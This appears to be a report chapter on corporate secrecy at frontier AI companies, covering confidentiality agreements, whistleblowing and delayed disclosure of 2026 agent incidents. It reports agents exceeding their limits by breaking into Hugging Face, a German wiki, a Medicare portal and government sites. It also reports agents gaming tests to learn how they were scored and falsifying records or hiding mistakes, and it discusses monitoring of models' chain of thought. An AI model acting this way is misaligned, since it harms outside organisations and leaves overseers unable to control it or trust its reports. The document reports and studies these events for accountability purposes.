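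Little else is public about contract terms in 2025 and 2026, and nothing published seems as detailed as the 2024 leak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but reports that Meta undermines it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. So at least one large developer still uses such agreements, and a company's published reporting policy is an unreliable guide to what its contracts forbid.

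### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

Its argument starts from the information asymmetry described earlier. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share what they know with governments. Insiders are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allow them to complain only to the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower protections, such as California's general statute, don't solve this because they focus on illegal acts, and many AI risks are not yet regulated. Legislators have since written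 statutes to address this gap.

The letter makes four demands. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, explains what kind of information each demand covers. He separates trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from the much wider category of confidential information, which can include anything a company hasn't published.

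| Demand | Information covered | Who may hear it |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no threats to vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| An anonymous reporting process | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert body |
| A culture of open criticism | The same, minus trade secrets | The public as well |
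| No retaliation for going public after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern | The public |

OpenAI had conceded most of the first demand before the letter appeared. The last demand is the most controversial because, according to Saunders, it can cover trade secrets. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

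### The case for confidentiality

A company may spend a lot of money discovering that a training method works, and a rival that hears about it gets the result for free. Companies would have less reason to do such research if any employee could give it away. Confidentiality may also improve safety, because leaked methods could help less careful developers catch up.

Some safety information is dangerous in itself. An engineer who wants to show that a company's monitoring misses certain attacks has to describe the attacks. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the most convincing proof is the answer it gave. Details of a company's network defences could help a thief steal the model. Nobody can take such information back once it is public, and the person who releases it may misjudge the danger because she has only some of the facts.

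Confidentiality also helps people be frank inside the company. Staff who assess risks need to write down half-formed worries, argue for unpopular positions and admit mistakes. If they expect their memos to leak to the press, they will write fewer, or have lawyers edit them first. Managers may stop inviting safety staff to meetings about launches. Then the people most likely to notice a danger would know less about it, which is the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. OpenAI made a related point in October 2026 when it defended dismissing three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. It said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

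Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the letter would let staff disclose confidential information at their own discretion. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have that discretion, because one person's bad judgment can cause it even if everyone else is sensible. Suppose 1,000 employees know a dangerous detail, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, and in practice fear of the consequences would hold many people back, but the letter asks companies to remove some of that fear.

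Non-disparagement agreements need a separate defence, because they only matter where confidentiality doesn't already apply. The usual defence is that a dismissed employee can tell one side of the story in public, while the company can't answer without exposing private details or inviting a lawsuit. The company therefore offers severance pay in exchange for a promise not to criticise it, and the employee is free to refuse. This is a fair argument for an ordinary severance deal, but not for OpenAI's release, which also went to people who had resigned and offered them only what they already owned. The argument is also weak when the criticism concerns a public danger rather than a bad manager.

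### Disclosure to regulators instead of the public

The letter already concedes much of this case. Three of its demands would still keep trade secrets from the public. Saunders would not protect, for example, an employee who ignores a working anonymous process and posts a rant containing intellectual property. He approves of an employee who reports a concern, waits 30 days without an answer and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible.

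Achiam's objection still has force against the fourth demand. The demand would let employees go public until an "adequate" process exists, or after the process has failed, but the letter doesn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice, the employee would decide. A fixed deadline like the one in Saunders's example would settle whether the company had replied, but not whether the reply was good enough.

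A narrower right avoids most of the difficulty by letting employees take any confidential information related to a danger to a regulator, or to an independent body with a duty to protect it, but not to the press. If one of the 1,000 employees is wrong, an official loses some time, but the dangerous detail stays secret. Saunders suggests that the independent body could announce that it had received several concerns about a company and considered its conduct irresponsible, without giving the details. US law already offers similar protection for reporting ordinary crimes. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confide a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* lists the Act among the laws behind the SEC complaint.

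The argument from frank debate still applies after this change, though less strongly, since managers may also dislike a regulator reading their memos. But a company has a much weaker claim to keep a danger from the authorities than from its competitors. A more serious problem is that the official who receives a report may lack the expertise to understand it or the power to stop a launch, which would make reporting futile however well protected the channel is. The choice between the narrow right and the letter's fourth demand therefore depends largely on the regulator. The case for letting staff publish secrets is weak if a competent regulator can act. Without such a regulator, a ban on going public leaves the company to judge its own conduct, and the fourth demand looks more reasonable, at least for information that wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

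### What a contract can prove

OpenAI's documents prove that it restricted what signers could say and show what they could lose by breaking the terms, but not which warnings the restriction stopped. Signers give different accounts of its effect.

Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure to sign, and Kokotajlo planned for the loss of most of his family's wealth. But Beth Barnes, the head of METR, signed the release and says it had little effect on her. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she recalled assuming that it couldn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. As far as she remembered, fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions, and she was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity. Later legal advice suggested that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable.

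Barnes thought that she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She attributed this mainly to ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. Informal power, as she described it, ranged from showing less enthusiasm for joint research to making life harder for a critic's colleagues. If she is right, abolishing every non-disparagement agreement would leave most of the pressure in place.

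The signatures on the "Right to Warn" letter fit her account. The letter appeared 12 days after OpenAI's memo, and five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed it gave their names. This is roughly what one would expect if the exit terms had been keeping people quiet, although the publicity could also have prompted them to speak. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They had not yet left, so the exit agreement can't have bound them, and by then the company had publicly promised not to take away vested equity.

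## Case reports: incidents and research that companies kept to themselves

Contracts restrict what employees can say, but the executives of a frontier AI company are free to publish most of what they know about its models. OpenAI's silence about its 2026 agent incidents is the best-documented example of corporate silence, largely because other people kept discovering the incidents.

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. During training and testing, OpenAI's agents evaded limits on their internet access, coordinated with one another when they should have worked alone, and entered other organisations' systems, mostly in search of answers to their tasks.

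### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious incident known so far was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to look at their own agents. They made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

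OpenAI told the public one day after finding out, which is quick, but it probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long. Hugging Face had already gone public and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Staff had also seen earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a server that supplied them with software. They closed that route, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker. They let the tests resume on 7 July, and a day later agents were back on the internet.

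OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance. It accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. If this account is right, and it rests on OpenAI's word, the failure in early July happened because knowledge was divided within the company, like the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, and nobody decided to hide anything.

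OpenAI's July announcement described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, the company corrected this, explaining that the model was a research prototype never intended for the public. It added that agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI had labelled its original findings preliminary, and the corrections seem to have done little harm, although companies often cite the risk of such mistakes as a reason to delay disclosure.

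On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and for the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a technical report after completing its review. It published the report on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

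### What METR found

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher published a separate account the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board, and that about 700 of those agents later joined the attack. OpenAI had included no such figures in its July announcement, and had said there that the models were after the test's solutions. METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

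In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified entries, always on a small scale. OpenAI relies on such records to work out what its agents did in other incidents, so even an honest review could miss something. METR's own review could also have missed something, because it had some 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

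The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, so METR did not examine the activity in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. METR praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and supplying more data when asked, but the company later dismissed staff who had worked with METR.

### The German wiki

While OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach, it had not told the public that its agents had also taken over part of DseWiki, a largely dormant German site about programming. A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A volunteer moderator began cleaning up on 2 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

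Researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August because they were looking for unauthorised AI behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. OpenAI confirmed the story only after Reuters published it in early September.

It is less clear when OpenAI learned of the incident. The researchers' group, the Nightingale collective, noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki, and inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. That would mean OpenAI stayed silent for about ten weeks. Reuters' sources gave a vaguer and possibly shorter period, saying that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges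 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

Unnamed employees also told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but its denial doesn't cover the executives, so fear may also have contributed to the silence.

OpenAI explained that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The second claim is partly true. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI had written that agents sometimes left each other notes in external systems, and had given an invented web address as a "hypothetical example that is highly representative of the behavior we saw". AI researchers could have learned from the post that agents did this, but the wiki's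 moderators could not have learned that it had happened on their site.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI may therefore have told a regulator about the incident while keeping it from the public. It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki fits neither category cleanly.

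After the story broke, volunteers started looking for more cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that they had found several, including a site with FBI crime statistics. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the count at 14 or more, but reported that much of it was unconfirmed and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a particular company.

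### Medicare and the US government sites

The best-documented delay is from Australia, where a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

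OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The agent had seen unpublished aggregate statistics and file names, but no patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". There were also delays within the Australian government. The agency's staff took almost 36 hours to see the email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

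On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two SEC websites and data from the US Census Bureau in unexpected ways, and that it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day Transluce, a research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reported that the incidents happened without the company's knowledge.

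Sam Altman responded that day that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". In his full statement, quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI's Agents Meddled With US Govt Sites*, he said this was because the company was trying to understand petabytes of logs, work with affected organisations and deal with the most severe cases first. OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties, and that a notice did not necessarily mean a significant security incident.

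| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | 24 May–2 July | Perhaps by 22 June; weeks before September at the latest | Early September | Reuters and outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | September, after the notice of 10 September | Australia's prime minister |
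| Six cases of misalignment | From October 2025 | 25 May for at least three | 16 September | OpenAI |
| US government sites | Summer 2026 | During its review, partly through Transluce | 25 September | OpenAI and Transluce |

OpenAI released the six smaller cases in the table with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They include models that hid their mistakes and models that uploaded files without permission. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates, which show that OpenAI had found the oldest case 114 days before releasing it. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI concedes that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often held cases back until it could publish several together. It also warns that the six were not all the cases it knew about.

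### The letters from Congress

Members of Congress had asked OpenAI about other incidents before most of these came out. The first letter, from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) and the Republican chairman of their cybersecurity subcommittee, requested a briefing on 31 July. On 10 August Representative Casar (2026) and 28 other House members sent 23 questions, including how often OpenAI's agents had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to any government or affected third party.

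OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to what it had already published. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed what it left out, including a count of such events. A footnote in OpenAI's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing them.

This reply looks worse in light of the Australian documents, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach at least 19 days earlier. The company had an example and did not give it. OpenAI was free to decline, because a letter from members of Congress is not a subpoena. It may also have wanted to tell Australia before American politicians, though it could have given a number without naming anyone. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the breach, but the question was about exactly this kind of event, and the company had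 three weeks to find out.

On 9 September Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents were using other sites and why it had not disclosed this. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

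Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and blamed a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found the first three intrusions itself in the review of 141,000 test runs described earlier. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. If that announcement prompted the review, as the timing suggests, Anthropic published within days of finding the problem, and most of the delay occurred because it hadn't noticed the intrusions. UK government testers reported a separate case involving Claude.

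Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN. In September, Google confirmed similar hacks of three companies, according to The Indian Express. The confirmations don't show how long Meta and Google had known about the incidents.

There seems to be no evidence that Anthropic, Google or Meta knowingly kept quiet about an incident like the one on the German wiki. They may have behaved better, or outsiders may have had less information. About half the accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, which made the company unusually easy to identify.

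OpenAI has also volunteered bad news. The blogger Zvi recounts that in July the company described unwanted behaviour that an internal model had shown during limited use and that existing tests had failed to catch.

### Research that companies hold back

Almost all the evidence about withheld research comes from former employees and unnamed staff, because an unpublished paper, unlike an agent's hack of a website, leaves no traces that outsiders can find.

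Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for highly capable AI, resigned in October 2024 partly because of limits on publishing, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. In his farewell post he wrote that some limits were reasonable and that he had helped write OpenAI's rules, but that the limits had become too much for him. His account is credible because he knew the rules well, but it doesn't identify any finding that the public missed.

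Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them had warned colleagues that the team was becoming an advocacy arm of the company. OpenAI replied that it had broadened the scope of its economic research. Both accounts could be true, because a team can publish more overall while dropping the papers its employer dislikes.

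Google DeepMind appears to withhold research mostly for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Such a delay protects an investment, as trade secrecy does, and probably does the public little harm. But a researcher also told the newspaper that the company had blocked work showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals. If so, the vetting also suppressed safety evidence, and an outsider would have no way to tell whether an unpublished paper was withheld for that reason or to protect an investment.

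### The end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, a machine-written summary of news reports. The team tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and had been losing its central role for some time. OpenAI replaced the team's first head in July 2024 without a public announcement, and the second had been in another job for weeks before he mentioned it on LinkedIn in April 2025. By then the company had spread the work across several teams and put decisions under an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members it did not name in its published safety framework.

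The dissolution doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI from reporting. In September it disclosed Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating and published its new framework for misalignment. Under that framework, any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be made public, and senior safety and alignment staff decide. But OpenAI no longer has a single team responsible for catastrophic risk, which makes it harder for an outsider or a new employee to know whom to ask. Even while the team existed, one former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had kept those promises.

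### Innocent explanations and what a delay can prove

OpenAI's reasons for waiting are generally plausible, but more so for some incidents than others. An unfinished investigation explains the 36 days before the technical report, since METR's researchers were still receiving new transcripts in mid-August. It is a weaker excuse in the case of the wiki, because a two-line notice to the moderators would have needed very little investigation.

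Duties to victims can also justify silence. If an agent has found a hole in someone's website, announcing it before the owner can fix it would help other attackers. Altman said the affected companies should decide whether to disclose such flaws. This justifies withholding details from the public, but the owner should still be told at once, and in the Medicare case the owner waited at least 29 days. OpenAI had reported the flaw in its own software server to the maker within a day. That was a single flaw in a product OpenAI depended on, whereas the Medicare breach was one result of an enormous review. Some delay was therefore inevitable, but a breach of a government health portal should have been among the first findings reported.

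Legal advice probably contributed to OpenAI's silence too. The company hired outside lawyers, and technical experts to assist them, and it faced a real legal risk because Australia is considering whether the agent's actions broke the law. Lawyers usually tell a client in this position to say little, which protects the company but does nothing for the people whose systems the agents entered. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a less innocent reason to avoid bad news.

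The length of a delay doesn't show which of these reasons was decisive. Most of the 83 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI is known to have noticed anything. Slow detection is evidence of poor monitoring, but only the time after discovery can count as corporate silence, and some of that is spent checking the facts. To show that the company chose to stay quiet, one would need to know when someone with the authority to disclose learned of the incident, what remained to be checked and who decided to wait. For the wiki, Reuters' sources provided part of this information. OpenAI provided more when it gave reasons for not disclosing it and did not claim that it hadn't known.

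Comparing companies by their average delay would also be misleading. The average leaves out incidents that a company never discloses and nobody else discovers, so a company that published every minor case after four months could look worse than one that published only what a victim had already revealed.

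## Case reports: staff who were dismissed and staff who spoke out

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. They believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information but hasn't told the public what the information was.

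### What the three were working on

Since late 2024, leading models have written out their reasoning before they answer. Staff can read this "chain of thought", which gives them one of their few chances to notice a model planning something it shouldn't. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve staff's ability to read it. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down.

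The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the draft.

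Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. Its scope caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The staff found chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, some of them set to delete automatically.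 About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Both say OpenAI's leaders mentioned the disappearing messages.

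Wang reports a quite different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says that OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it, and that her phone showed the two inboxes as one. By her account, she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

All three deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

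### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly to outside experts. They also wanted clear rules for such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

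OpenAI had evidently seen the letter earlier. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a research leader told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In its public statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, OpenAI repeated that it agreed, but also alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It wrote that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

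The company has since told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also told NPR, whose article KJZZ republished, that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that staff weren't approved to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. That makes Wang's case harder to follow, because Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for that access.

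The public still doesn't know what information the three researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, which rule they supposedly broke, or whether others who broke it kept their jobs. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that a company with good reasons for firing someone may have legal, ethical and practical difficulties in sharing them. If the secret was an unreleased model design, describing the breach would reveal part of it. But naming the rule would reveal very little. The three also say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation, which it could have done without publishing anything.

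The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far it hasn't. Later in October OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Around the same time Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but excluded model architectures from what its employees should tell them, apparently the same kind of secret OpenAI was trying to protect. None of the three seems to have sued.

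### Was it retaliation?

Several things point towards retaliation. All three had pressed for more outside scrutiny or slower development, and none received written reasons for their dismissal. Korbak's contact with METR was part of his job. The dismissals also came at an awkward time, two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside evaluator (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

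On the other hand, OpenAI had put up with a lot of criticism from these same people. In posts collected by Zvi, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A leak to the press is also an ordinary reason for an inquiry, and OpenAI had some cause to be nervous. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a man accused of bugging the company's sensitive meetings was arrested around that time.

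The inquiry ended with three critics losing their jobs, which is perhaps less suspicious than it looks. People who campaign for outside oversight tend to talk to outsiders, so anyone searching for a leak would look at them early, whatever their managers thought of their views. The disappearing messages are ambiguous too. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and he is probably right that many people use them, but they also deleted the records that might have cleared him.

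The inquiry may have been mishandled. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni partly wished that it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, nobody set out to punish criticism, but OpenAI still dismissed people over contacts that it had approved or even assigned.

The public evidence doesn't settle the question. OpenAI has the evidence that might, including any surviving messages and its records of how it treated others who broke the same rule. A court could order the company to produce this evidence, but OpenAI's current arbitration terms generally cover retaliation claims, so a lawsuit might end in a private hearing.

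### Did it frighten their colleagues?

The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was right about the breach. In Morrison and Milliken's example of the missed promotion, colleagues drew their own conclusions without knowing the reason for it. OpenAI's staff may know little more than that three people who worked on safety, two of them in close contact with outside researchers, lost their jobs on the same day.

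There is little direct evidence of fear. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid of raising safety concerns, but his account is second-hand and he has an obvious interest in the matter. Zvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly on the dismissals. Staff may have kept quiet out of fear, but they may also have been following a lawyer's instructions or not known what had happened.

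The best reason to expect a chilling effect is that OpenAI hasn't explained which contact with evaluators it allows. If it had announced that the three lost their jobs for using Signal, their colleagues could have kept talking to METR over the company's own Slack. Without an explanation, employees are safest talking to evaluators as little as possible. Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Evaluators depend on employees to point them to the right logs and explain what they are looking at, so OpenAI could keep every contract with evaluators and still get weaker evaluations.

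OpenAI's public praise for open debate will probably do little to reassure anyone. Zvi argues that the company would have endorsed the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, so staff need a signal that requires the company to give something up. Clear written rules for contact with outsiders would be a start.

### Earlier dismissals

In 2020, Google executives blocked AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's paper on the risks of language models, although her manager had approved it, according to AIWI. Gebru said that Google fired her. But Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research, that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that Google had accepted her resignation. An open letter supporting her drew 7,000 signatures.

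In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, Silicon UK reported. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had also sent the board a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage, and he says he received an official warning for it. By his account, OpenAI told him it was firing him instead of warning him again because of the memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman later denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure.

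In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that the company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

Outsiders can't confirm either side's version in these cases. An employer who wants to get rid of a critic can usually find a broken rule if it looks hard enough, and some critics really do break rules. Aschenbrenner's case may also help explain why OpenAI was so vague in 2026. Aschenbrenner says he was given an explicit reason, and Zvi thinks that reason made the company look worse. If OpenAI's lawyers drew the same lesson, they would have advised it to say as little as possible the next time, even if it had a good case.

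### Tracing leaks with an AI model

An employee who is afraid to speak openly can talk to a reporter anonymously, but AI models are making anonymity harder to keep. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal Slack messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it news articles based on leaks, and it compared them with internal records to work out who had access to the information. The report rests on a single unnamed source, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way or used the tool in its search for the source of the Astra leak.

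An example with invented numbers shows why such a tool matters. Suppose 400 people could have known a leaked fact, and the company is determined to punish one of them. If it picks at random, each has a 0.25% chance of being punished. If the tool narrows the list to ten people, including the real source, her risk rises to 10%. The frightened employee in the earlier model speaks only when that risk is below 2.5%, so the tool would silence her.

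Companies are entitled to look for people who give trade secrets to rivals or publish details that could help someone cause harm. But the same search would find an employee who told a reporter about a skipped safety test.

### Staff who spoke openly in 2026

Even so, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". When Wang posted about the petition, it had almost 1,400 signatories, which she guessed was 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. The dismissed employees claim that nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

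The petition is weak evidence about fear, though, because employees had little reason to fear punishment for signing something their own leaders had signed. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, among the signatories.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Within days, current employees were posting warnings under their own names, including Julie Steele of OpenAI, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within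 a decade above 10%. Other current researchers have spoken on the record in a video project by Palisade, a non-profit that studies AI risks.

Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme. If he is right, much of that silence came from fear of reputational harm, which a law against retaliation would have done little to reduce. People began to speak out once enough respected colleagues had said the same thing.

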